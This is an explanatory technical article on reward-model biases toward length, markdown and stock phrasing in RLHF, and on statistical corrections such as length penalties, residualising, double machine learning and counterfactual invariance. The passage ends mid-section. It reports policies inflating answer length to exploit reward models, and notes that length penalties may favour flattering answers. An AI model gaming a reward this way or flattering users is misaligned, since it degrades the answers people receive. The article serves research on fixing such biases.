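# Regressing length, format and template effects out of reward models

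## Reward models and the surface features they reward

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of answers, the network learns to predict their choices, and it can then score as many more answers as training requires. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some versions, another AI system makes the comparisons instead of people.

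Nobody observes the true quality of an answer directly, so a reward model has only comparisons between answers to learn from. The preferred answers in these comparisons tend to be longer, use markdown (the light markup behind headings, bullet points and bold type), or open with a stock phrase. A model can predict a fair number of the choices from such traits alone, and its scores then rise with a trait even where the trait doesn't make the answer better. A property that changes the score but isn't part of true quality is called a nuisance feature. Researchers have studied length the most, partly because it is easy to count.

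### Learning a score from comparisons

A labeller sees one prompt and two answers, and marks the better answer. To get from such marks to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that the labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

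P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give even odds.

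Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), in its summary of the standard method, gives the loss for each pair as −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The next update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and it is larger if the labeller chose B, because the network had scored B lower. The network often starts as a copy of a language model that already follows instructions, with one linear layer added to produce the score.

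The loss does not record why an answer won. Suppose a 200-word answer beats a 100-word answer because it avoids a factual error. The update can strengthen the network's response to any difference between the answers, including both accuracy and length. Only other pairs in the data can separate the effects of accuracy and length.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model, called the policy, writes N answers to a prompt (say, 64), and the reward model scores each one. The highest-scoring answer is kept, with no further training. If several of the 64 are about equally good, a small bonus for length is enough to decide which one is kept.

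Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy towards strange text on which the score is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

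π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Take a starting model that gives a short and a long answer equally often, and let the two be equally good. If the reward model gives the long one an extra point, the optimised policy writes the long one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.5. The size of the bonus matters here, as well as the order of the scores; in best-of-N selection only the order counts.

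The reward model's score can also reach the policy through labelled data. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model in the training loop. In their pipeline, the starting model writes pairs of answers and people label them. A reward model can do the labelling instead by scoring several answers to a prompt, with the highest-scoring answer labelled as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the reward model favours longer answers, that bias passes into the labels and then into the policy.

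### Scores have no common zero

Adding five points to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between rewards. The optimised policy also stays the same, because the shift multiplies both the weight of every answer and Z(x) by exp(5/β). Best-of-N selection still picks the same answer. Rafailov and colleagues state the first two results as lemmas for any shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows the cancellation for rankings of more than two answers.

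*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift does change the individual updates of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job), but not those of DPO. In practice, PPO may therefore reach the same optimal policy through different updates.

Preference data cannot fix the level of a reward model's scores for any one prompt, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to that prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A poem that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax law that scores 3. Subtracting points for length, however, lowers the scores of long answers more than those of short answers to the same prompt, so it can change what the policy does.

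### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Two correlations can be used to test whether a reward model favours length. The pooled correlation is between score and length across all answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, usually by computing a correlation for each prompt and averaging. The two can even have opposite signs, as in this invented example.

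| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | 50 | 1.0 |
| | 100 | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 0.6 |
| How do vaccines work? | 400 | 3.0 |
| | 450 | 2.8 |
| | 500 | 2.6 |

Within each prompt the longer answer scores lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Over all six rows it is +0.92, because the vaccine question gets longer answers and also happens to have higher scores. By the argument above, subtracting two points from every vaccine answer changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimised policy. But it lowers the pooled correlation from +0.92 to −0.23, while the within-prompt correlation stays at −1.

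So the pooled figure depends partly on something that doesn't affect behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the slope from a pooled regression is a weighted mixture of the slope within prompts and the slope between prompt averages. They expect the gap to be wide for length in particular, because a prompt's difficulty drives the average length of its answers. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one.

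Something like the invented table does seem to occur in practice. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. The pooled correlation between its scores and answer length was +0.37 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers. The within-prompt correlation averaged −0.06 over 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because they come from different answers and only the first is a rank correlation, and −0.06 is close to zero. Still, anyone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the model clearly favors long answers, when it does not favor them in best-of-N selection on the AlpacaEval instructions.

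### How much of the early gains came from length

Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF makes answers longer, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward models. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a small open language model, on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (people comparing long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as the preference) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). They measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt, using eight answers per prompt, so the problem described above does not affect their result.

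| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length in tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

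For the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the score rose within each bucket. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points, or 2% of the gain, remained when answers of similar length were compared. The 2% figure is a little unreliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, the share rose to 15%, which is still small. On Stack the starting answers were already near the length limit, so there was less room to raise the score by writing more.

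The last row comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a score that depended only on how close the answer came to a target length, then ran PPO on that score. The resulting policies did about as well against the starting model as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favor long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were longer (141 tokens) than the ones from the length-trained policy (118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the policy reached the target length through more descriptive writing. A length reward was thus enough to reproduce the gain, but this does not show that the gain consisted only of extra words.

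The preference data favored longer answers only mildly, in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. A 56% preference turned into a correlation of 0.72 because the network learned length more easily than the other differences between answers. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that for most of them the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, meaning that the network learned little from them. The pairs with a large gap were mostly ones where length predicted the preferred answer, and the network's confident mistakes were mostly pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

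These results come from small models from 2023. Fein and colleagues found that several reward models in use in 2025 and 2026, trained on curated data, err the other way and penalise verbosity. A correction that assumes reward models score long answers too highly would make those models worse.

### The fixed length penalty

The simplest correction charges every answer the same price per token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · length(y).

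Singhal and colleagues tried an early form of length penalty. They added (1 − length/N) · s to the score, where N is a maximum length and s is the recent spread of the rewards. The added s is the same for every answer, so it cancels out, leaving a penalty of s/N per token. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty partly worked. Mean length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated judges preferred the penalised policy's answers to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Park and colleagues proposed a length-regularised version of DPO in 2024. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, at its idealised optimum, this version yields the same policy as a fixed penalty per token.

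Lamparth and colleagues tested the penalty on more recent models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong 2025 reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, mean length fell from 204 tokens to 188 and then 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 61%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 52% and then 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose. The fall at the highest penalty is statistically significant, but with only four runs its size is uncertain (the 95% interval around the 41% is 29% to 52%). Training without a penalty had lengthened answers only from 192 tokens to 204, so there may not have been much length bias to remove, and a penalty of 8 was probably far too high.

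The method does not determine how large the length penalty λ should be. If λ is too low, the policy keeps padding its answers. If it is too high, it penalises answers that are long because the question requires it, an error known as overcorrection. For a reward model that already penalises verbosity, the right λ might even be negative.

An obvious remedy is to estimate λ from the scores by regressing score on length, then subtract the part that length predicts. Statisticians call this residualising. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Residualising can go wrong, as the invented table shows. In a pooled regression on its six answers, the score rises by 0.52 points per 100 words, but within each prompt it falls by 0.40. Subtracting the pooled estimate would make the score fall by 0.92 within each prompt,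 more than doubling the existing penalty on length. Regressing within prompts avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show whether longer answers to a prompt score differently because of their length or because they are better or worse answers, so it may still subtract the wrong amount.

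## Theory: what partialling out can and cannot recover

Even among answers to the same prompt, the slope of score on length combines the bonus for length itself with any difference in quality between longer and shorter answers. It is easier to see what a correction removes in an invented example where both parts are fixed in advance.

Take many answers to one prompt. Quality q and length L are on standardised scales (mean zero, standard deviation one), and their correlation is 0.4, so better answers tend to be longer. The score is

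r = q + 0.5L,

which is true quality plus half a point for each standard deviation of length. The right correction would subtract 0.5L and leave q.

A regression of r on L alone gives a slope of 0.9. Of this, 0.5 is the length bonus and 0.4 arises because longer answers tend to be better. Subtracting 0.9L leaves q − 0.4L. This new score is uncorrelated with length, but it penalises longer answers. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one used to score 0.5 higher and now scores 0.4 lower. The correlation between score and true quality falls from 0.934 to 0.917.

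If score and quality are jointly normal, the average quality of the answer kept by best-of-N selection is proportional to their correlation, so the correction loses about 2% of the benefit of selecting. Subtracting 0.5L instead would have raised the correlation to 1. Zero correlation with length is the wrong target here, because even a perfect score would have a correlation of 0.4 with length.

### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

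Economists in the early twentieth century disagreed about how to handle trends in their data. Some removed the trend from each series before running a regression, while others included time as an extra variable. In 1933, Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved that the two methods give the same coefficient. Lovell's *Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series and Multiple Regression* (1963) extended the result from trends to any set of variables.

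Let y be an outcome, d the variable of interest and x the other variables, or controls. Least squares fits y = βd + γx + e. The theorem gives another route to β:

1. Regress d on x and keep the residual d̃, the part of d that x does not predict.
2. Regress y on x and keep the residual ỹ.
3. Regress ỹ on d̃. The slope is β.

The proof is short. Least squares makes the error e uncorrelated with d and x, and therefore with d̃. The residual d̃ is also uncorrelated with x. So in the covariance of y with d̃, the terms in x and e vanish, which leaves

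cov(y, d̃) = β · cov(d, d̃) = β · var(d̃).

The last step holds because d and d̃ differ only by a multiple of x. Dividing by var(d̃) gives β. Replacing y with ỹ does not change the result, since y and ỹ also differ only by a multiple of x. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualising the regressor is crucial but residualising the outcome is not.

In the invented case, the score r is the outcome, length L is the variable of interest and quality q is the control. Regressing L on q leaves the residual L − 0.4q, which has variance 0.84. The residual's covariance with r is 0.42, so the estimated coefficient on length is 0.42/0.84 = 0.5, which is the true bonus. Subtracting 0.5L from r recovers q exactly.

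The theorem needs no assumption about where the data came from. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) calls it a fact of pure linear algebra. For the same reason, it cannot show that a coefficient is an effect. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the algebra only supports reading a regression coefficient as a slope between residuals, although people often read it as the effect of one variable with everything else held the same. Whether that slope is also the effect of adding words to an answer depends on which variables the controls include.

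### Using the residual as a reward

Statisticians usually compute residuals only to estimate the coefficient β. In reward correction, the residual is instead the reward used to train a policy. The nearest older practice is seasonal adjustment, where economists publish the adjusted series for others to use. Lovell showed that any nontrivial method of seasonal adjustment distorts the data to some extent.

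Residualising the score on length also uses length as the control, which is the wrong role for measuring a length bonus. This is step 2 of the theorem, and it helps estimate the effect of *quality* at a given length. To complete that estimate, we would also residualise quality on length, which gives q − 0.4L, and regress the residual score on that residual, which gives the correct slope of 1. The residual score is therefore the part of quality that length does not predict. To measure what length contributes, we need length as the variable of interest (the treatment, in the language of causal inference) and quality as the control, which requires a measure of quality.

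Lamparth and colleagues write the correction in a general form. Let φ₁ to φ_K be surface features of an answer, such as its length and its number of bullet points, and take the best linear fit of the score on all of them:

r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with every feature (on scales with mean zero). The correction for feature i subtracts its coefficient times the feature:

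M_i(r) = r − g_iφ_i.

They describe this operator as the population version of Frisch-Waugh-Lovell partialling out, meaning it averages over a whole distribution of answers instead of a sample. Their lemma is that, on the distribution used to fit the coefficients, the corrected score has a coefficient of zero on feature i and unchanged coefficients on the others. This follows from the fit above, because removing one term leaves the other terms and the remainder unchanged.

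A zero coefficient on length after correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. If length is the only feature in the regression, its coefficient g is 0.9 and the corrected score is q − 0.4L. If the regression also includes true quality, the coefficient on length is 0.5 and the corrected score is q. The lemma holds in both cases, so the corrected score has a zero coefficient on length either way. Lamparth and colleagues state that the operator removes an association rather than a direct effect, which can be identified only by intervening on the feature or by making independence assumptions that preference data do not justify.

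The zero slope is also guaranteed only on the original answers. Suppose a trained policy writes answers with the same spread of lengths but a correlation of 0.1 between quality and length. On those answers, the slope of q − 0.4L on length is −0.3.

Subtracting a feature also changes the spread of the scores. In the invented case, the standard deviation falls from 1.28 to 0.92. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of score differences, so at the same β the policy moves less. Lamparth and colleagues show that this is equivalent to restoring the old spread and multiplying β by the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one, here 1.4. Comparing policies trained on the original and corrected scores therefore mixes the effect of removing length with that of a stronger KL penalty, unless the developer rescales the corrected scores.

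### When residualising on length alone helps

Now let the bonus be b and the correlation between quality and length p, so that r = q + bL. The slope on length is b + p, and the residual is q − pL whatever the bonus was. The correlation with true quality is

before: (1 + bp) / √(1 + b² + 2bp)

after: √(1 − p²).

For a positive bonus and a positive p, both are positive, so the correction helps when the square of the second exceeds the square of the first:

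(1 − p²)(1 + b² + 2bp) > (1 + bp)².

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(b + p) · [b(1 − 2p²) − p] > 0.

The first factor is positive. For p between 0 and 0.71 (more exactly 1/√2), the condition is therefore

b > p / (1 − 2p²).

At p = 0.4 the bonus must exceed 0.59 for the correction to help, so a bonus of 0.5 is too small. The threshold is only 0.22 at p = 0.2, but it rises to 2.14 at p = 0.6, and when p is above 0.71 no positive bonus is large enough. The correction roughly replaces an error of +bL with an error of −pL, which is worthwhile when the bonus is large and length has little to do with quality. At p = 0 the residual is exactly q. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* assumes this case when it treats length and true quality as independent.

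The formula also covers reward models that already penalise verbosity. If b = −0.3 and p = 0.4, the slope of score on length is still positive, at 0.1, so a developer who looked only at the slope would conclude that the model favours long answers. Subtracting 0.1L increases the penalty at equal quality from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers the score's correlation with true quality from 0.95 to 0.92.

Scores and lengths alone, however many are collected, are not enough to tell which case applies. A slope of 0.9 could come from a length bonus of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 between quality and length, or from a bonus of 0.9 with quality unrelated to length. With a suitable scale for quality, the two cases would produce the same cloud of points. Residualising makes the score worse in the first case and perfect in the second.

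### Prompt indicators

Part of the association between quality and length comes from differences between prompts, and this part is easy to remove by controlling for the prompt with indicator variables. Each prompt's indicator equals 1 for its own answers and 0 for all others. Regressing the score on the indicators fits each prompt's mean score, because the mean minimises squared error, so the residual is the score minus that mean. Regressing length on them likewise subtracts the prompt's mean length. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient on length in a regression of score on length and the indicators is the slope from regressing these centred scores on these centred lengths.

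In the earlier table of answers about Mongolia and vaccines, centring gives lengths of −50, 0 and 50 words and scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for both prompts. The slope is −0.40 per 100 words, as before. Subtracting two points from the score of every vaccine answer does not change these centred values, but it moves the pooled slope from +0.52 to −0.02. A pooled correction would therefore change even though the optimised policy does not.

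Lamparth and colleagues give a centred form of their operator that avoids this. It estimates the coefficient from centred data, then subtracts the coefficient times length. Using raw or centred length in the subtraction leads to the same optimised policy, because the two resulting rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Centring does not rescue the invented case of q and L, which has a single prompt and is therefore centred already.

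### Robinson's model and double machine learning

Quality is unlikely to enter a score as a straight line, and any measure of it will probably have several parts, such as factual accuracy, coverage and clarity. The economist Peter Robinson's partially linear model of 1988 allows for this. With score r, length L and quality measures X, it reads

r = θL + g(X) + u

L = m(X) + v,

where g and m can have any shape, u averages zero at every combination of X and L, and v averages zero at every X. The number of interest is θ, the bonus for length. Statisticians call g and m nuisance functions, because one has to deal with them on the way to θ. The term is unfortunate in this setting, since length is the nuisance feature and the nuisance functions describe quality and its relation to length.

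Averaging the first equation over answers with the same X gives ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X), where ℓ(X) is the average score at X. Subtracting this from the original equation removes g:

r − ℓ(X) = θ(L − m(X)) + u.

So one needs two predictions, the score from X and the length from X. The estimate is the slope of one residual on the other:

θ̂ = Σ (L − m̂(X))(r − ℓ̂(X)) / Σ (L − m̂(X))².

These are the three steps of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, with flexible predictors in place of linear regressions. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) worked out how to do this with random forests, neural networks and similar methods in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. "Double" refers to the two predictions.

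A simpler plan would be to learn g, subtract it from the score and regress what remains on length. But machine-learning methods pull their predictions towards simpler functions to avoid fitting noise, which biases them. Suppose, in the invented case, that the learned g is 20% too small, 0.8q instead of q. The leftover 0.2q is correlated with length, so the estimated bonus is 0.58 instead of 0.50. The residual-on-residual estimate, with both of its predictions 20% too small, is 0.519. If the predictions are 10% too small, the simpler plan gives 0.54 and the residual-on-residual estimate is 0.505. Halving the prediction error halves the error in the simpler plan's estimate and cuts the error in the residual-on-residual estimate to about a quarter.

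This insensitivity is Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The equation that determines θ is

average of [r − ℓ(X) − θ(L − m(X))] · (L − m(X)) = 0.

A small change to ℓ or m from its true value leaves the left-hand side unchanged to first order. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that, for their closely related estimator, the main remaining bias is the average product of the errors in the two nuisance functions. Errors of about 0.1 in each would contribute about 0.01, which is on the order of ordinary sampling error with 10,000 observations. In their simulation with random forests, the simple plan's estimates lie well to one side of the truth, while the orthogonal estimates centre on it.

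A different bias arises when the same answers serve both to train the predictors and to estimate θ. As an extreme case, let a predictor memorise every score. All the score residuals are then zero, and so is θ̂, whatever the true bonus. Milder overfitting does milder damage of the same kind. Cross-fitting prevents it:

1. Split the data at random into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, train both predictors on the other four and compute residuals on the part left out.
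3. Pool the residuals from all five parts and run the final regression.

Every answer contributes to the estimate, but each answer's residual comes from a predictor that was not trained on it. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) advises keeping all observations of one unit together when units appear repeatedly. For reward models, this presumably means putting all answers to a prompt in the same part of the data.

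Ahrens and colleagues show how much cross-fitting can matter in a simulation where the true effect is zero. The simulation has 1,000 observations and 200 instrumental variables, which shift the treatment and affect the outcome only through it. All the estimators are orthogonal, so they differ mainly in how much they overfit. Boosted trees without cross-fitting give an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contains zero. With cross-fitting, the average is −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contain zero.

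Double machine learning still needs reasonably good predictors. A common requirement is that their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method achieves this for a high-dimensional function unless the function has some simplifying structure. They also found that estimates can vary substantially between sensible choices of learner.

### How well quality has to be measured

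If quality is measured with noise, the estimated length bonus is biased even when the predictors are perfect. In the invented case, replace q with a rating z = q + noise, where the noise has variance one and is independent of everything else. Regressing L on z gives a slope of 0.2 and leaves a residual with variance 0.92. The covariance of that residual with the score is 0.66, so the estimated bonus is 0.66/0.92, or about 0.72. The estimate is too high because adjusting for the rating removes only part of the quality that is correlated with length, and the regression attributes the rest to length. More answers would not bring the estimate closer to the true value of 0.5. Neither would cross-fitting, which deals with errors in the learned functions, not in the ratings.

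| Correction | Score left over | Correlation with length | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q + 0.5L | 0.70 | 0.934 |
| Length alone | q − 0.4L | 0 | 0.917 |
| Length, controlling for noisy quality | q − 0.22L | 0.20 | 0.977 |
| Length, controlling for true quality | q | 0.40 | 1 |

A noisy rating is still far better than none. If the noise has variance s², the estimate exceeds the true bonus by ps²/(1 + s² − p²). With p = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the corrected score beats the original as long as s² is below 7. At s² = 7, the rating's correlation with true quality is only 0.35, so this condition seems easy to meet.

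The kind of error in the ratings does matter. Suppose the raters favour length as much as the reward model does, so that z = q + 0.5L. The rating then equals the score, and the estimated bonus is zero. If the raters' bonus is 0.25, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. In general, the regression recovers only the amount by which the reward model's bonus exceeds the raters'. This is a serious limitation because the obvious sources of ratings, people and language models, may both favour long answers. Where answers can be checked against a known solution, this problem can be avoided, for example by estimating length offsets separately for correct and incorrect answers.

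Omitting a feature that correlates with length can also bias the estimated length bonus. Suppose the score also includes 0.3 points per unit of markdown, and that markdown rises by 0.5 units per unit of length among equally good answers. If the regression doesn't control for markdown, the estimated length bonus rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Subtracting 0.65L then leaves the markdown bonus in place and adds a length penalty that offsets it only on average.

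### Why the full text cannot be the control

Quality is hard to measure, but the whole text of an answer can't be used as a substitute for a measure of quality when estimating the effect of length. The text determines the length, so controlling for it leaves no variation in length to study. Double machine learning can use text as a control in other settings. Ahrens and colleagues re-analyse data from MTurk, an online market for small jobs, where the outcome is how long a job takes to fill, the treatment is the pay and the controls include the text of the posting. In that setting, pay can still differ between postings with nearly the same text.

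If X is the full text, it determines length exactly, so every residual L − m(X) is zero and the formula for θ̂ becomes zero divided by zero. This violates the overlap condition, which requires answers with different values of the feature to occur at each level of the controls. For a yes-or-no treatment, Ahrens and colleagues state the condition as a probability of treatment strictly between 0 and 1 at every value of the controls. If all the best answers use markdown, for instance, the data contain no evidence about what markdown adds to their scores.

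Overlap can also fail partially. If the controls predict 99% of the variation in length, the estimate relies on the remaining 1%, and its standard error is about ten times what it would be if the controls were unrelated to length. An embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, could well predict length that accurately. The controls should therefore be a summary that leaves length free to vary, such as a correctness label or a rating.

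Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if average true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Their definition needs a similar condition, so they assume that nearly every answer has a counterpart that differs on this feature and matches it on all the others. Otherwise the other features could determine this one completely, and it would count as spurious only because it could not vary. They give exclamation marks as a difficult case, because long and short answers can contain the same number of them, but a very short answer has no room for many. Very short answers also have no room for many bullet points or headings, so a regression on both length and formatting counts has little variation among short answers with which to separate their effects.

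### Orthogonal methods in preference learning

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use orthogonality to train a reward model, though not to remove a bias from one. Their extra data are the times people take to choose. In the psychological model they adopt, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference r between the two options, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold. With the threshold set to one, and the choice Y coded as +1 or −1, this implies

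r = average choice / average response time.

Decision times are most useful when one option is much better. People choose the better option 99.8% of the time at a difference of 3 and 99.97% at a difference of 4, so it is hard to distinguish these differences from a handful of choices. But the average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

The average response time t for a given pair is a nuisance function, and a loss built directly on the formula, (Y − r·t)², passes errors in t straight into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

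(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where T is the observed time and r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward, for example from choices alone. When r₀ and r agree, t cancels and leaves Y − T·r, which is why small errors in t do little harm. For linear rewards, with sample splitting or cross-fitting, they prove that the variance of the estimate grows polynomially with the size of the rewards, compared with exponentially for choices alone. The method also did better in their experiments, which included preferences between images.

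*Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) uses debiasing to infer which of two language models people prefer on a given kind of prompt. It lets each model's Bradley-Terry score vary with the prompt, estimates these functions flexibly, and corrects the resulting comparison with weighted residuals from all the pairs of models that people have compared. This gives valid confidence intervals even for two models that nobody compared directly. The method ranks models but does not adjust the reward for individual answers.

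Developers fit reward models by gradient descent. In *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) study this kind of training when the loss contains an estimated nuisance function with error δ. Training settles in a region around the right answer, and their bound on the size of that region scales with δ⁴ for an orthogonal loss and with δ² otherwise. One of their examples is Robinson's model, written as a loss, but they do not study preference data.

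A limited search found no reward-model correction that uses double machine learning with cross-fitting. The closest match was *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which also has two models, one that fits the length bias and one that gives the reward. Training alternates between them every eight steps. The reward model learns from preferences as usual, with an added penalty on the absolute correlation between its scores and the other model's predictions. This penalty does not control for quality. In the invented case, it would be zero for q − 0.4L and positive for q, so only the preference data could move the reward model towards q.

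## Theory: when a feature is a nuisance and when it is part of quality

The invented example assumed a correlation of 0.4 between quality and length. What a correction should remove depends on the cause of such a correlation, and very different causes can produce the same slope.

### Padding, completeness and common causes

Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, the score rises by 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length. This may happen only because raters skim, mistake length for effort and prefer padded answers, and the reward model learns the same preference. In that case the score is r = q + 0.4L, where quality q is unrelated to length L (in standard deviations), and regressing out length leaves exactly q.

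The slope is the same if longer answers score higher because they cover more. An answer about a drug needs extra sentences to mention its interactions with other drugs. Suppose each standard deviation of length brings content worth 0.4 points and the reward model is perfect, so r = q. Residualising leaves q − 0.4L. An answer that gained 0.4 points by covering the interactions then loses them for its extra length, so the correction removes credit it deserved.

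Third, something else may cause both length and quality. Suppose half the answers come from a strong model that writes long, good ones and half from a weak model that writes short, bad ones. Suppose also that length and quality are unrelated among answers from the same model. A perfect reward model can again show a slope of 0.4 over the whole pool, but residualising penalises the longer of two equally good answers from the same model. The policy in training is a single model, so this correction pushes it towards shorter answers even though length never raised its score.

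An indicator variable for the author model would fix this, just as prompt indicators account for hard questions that get both long answers and high scores. Other shared causes of length and score are harder to record. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions that get long technical answers and who also prefer such answers. Preference datasets rarely record who was an expert.

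Editing an answer can help distinguish these cases. Adding filler raises the score only in the padding case. Adding a missing fact should raise the score in all of them, because it makes the answer better. The effect of length therefore depends on which words are added.

### What counts as spurious

Lamparth and colleagues divide features into spurious ones, as defined earlier, and structurally relevant ones. In symbols, with E for the average, R for true quality, φᵢ for the feature and x for the prompt, the feature is spurious if

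E[R | x, all φⱼ with j ≠ i] does not depend on φᵢ.

In the padding case, length is spurious. In the completeness case, length is relevant if it is the only feature on the list. If the list also includes the number of useful points an answer covers, length may become spurious, because longer answers are no better than shorter ones that cover the same points. In the case of the strong and weak models, length counts as relevant unless the list includes which model wrote the answer, even though adding words does not improve quality.

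The definition also has a causal version, in which a feature is spurious if it affects true quality only through other features on the list. The two versions agree if the features vary freely enough, no effects cancel exactly, and there is no unrecorded common cause. The strong and weak models break the last condition.

We cannot tell from preference data which features are spurious, because the data record what raters chose, not true quality. Raters who reward padding and raters who reward completeness can make the same choices on the same pairs, however many pairs they label. Choices also vary with the raters. Lamparth and colleagues cite Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested the rule "prefer neutrality over information". Where it applied, the rule matched 58% of human labels in one preference dataset, PRISM, and 41% in another, Chatbot Arena.

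Length is an awkward case because it is tied to quality in several ways. Longer answers can be more comprehensive, but models also ramble when they are unsure, and those answers tend to be worse. Lamparth and colleagues also found a link with flattery in 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people who, in other users' judgement, had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controls for model and prompt. The association is observational, but it suggests that penalising length could favour flattery in such conversations.

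Overcorrection can have two sources. One is a coefficient that is too large, which can be fixed by subtracting less. The other is a feature that itself carries information about quality, and rescaling generally doesn't fix that. For example, when some answers are long because of padding and others because of content, any single per-word penalty that lowers the scores of the first group also lowers the scores of the second.

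### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal by imagining an edit. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the feature had taken the value z, with all else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Applied to length, this means an answer would get the same score whether its author had written it in 100 words or 200. Nobody observes both versions, so they derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. The condition depends on the causal direction:

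- Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it helped them, so the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause links feature and label, an invariant predictor must be independent of the feature across all texts.
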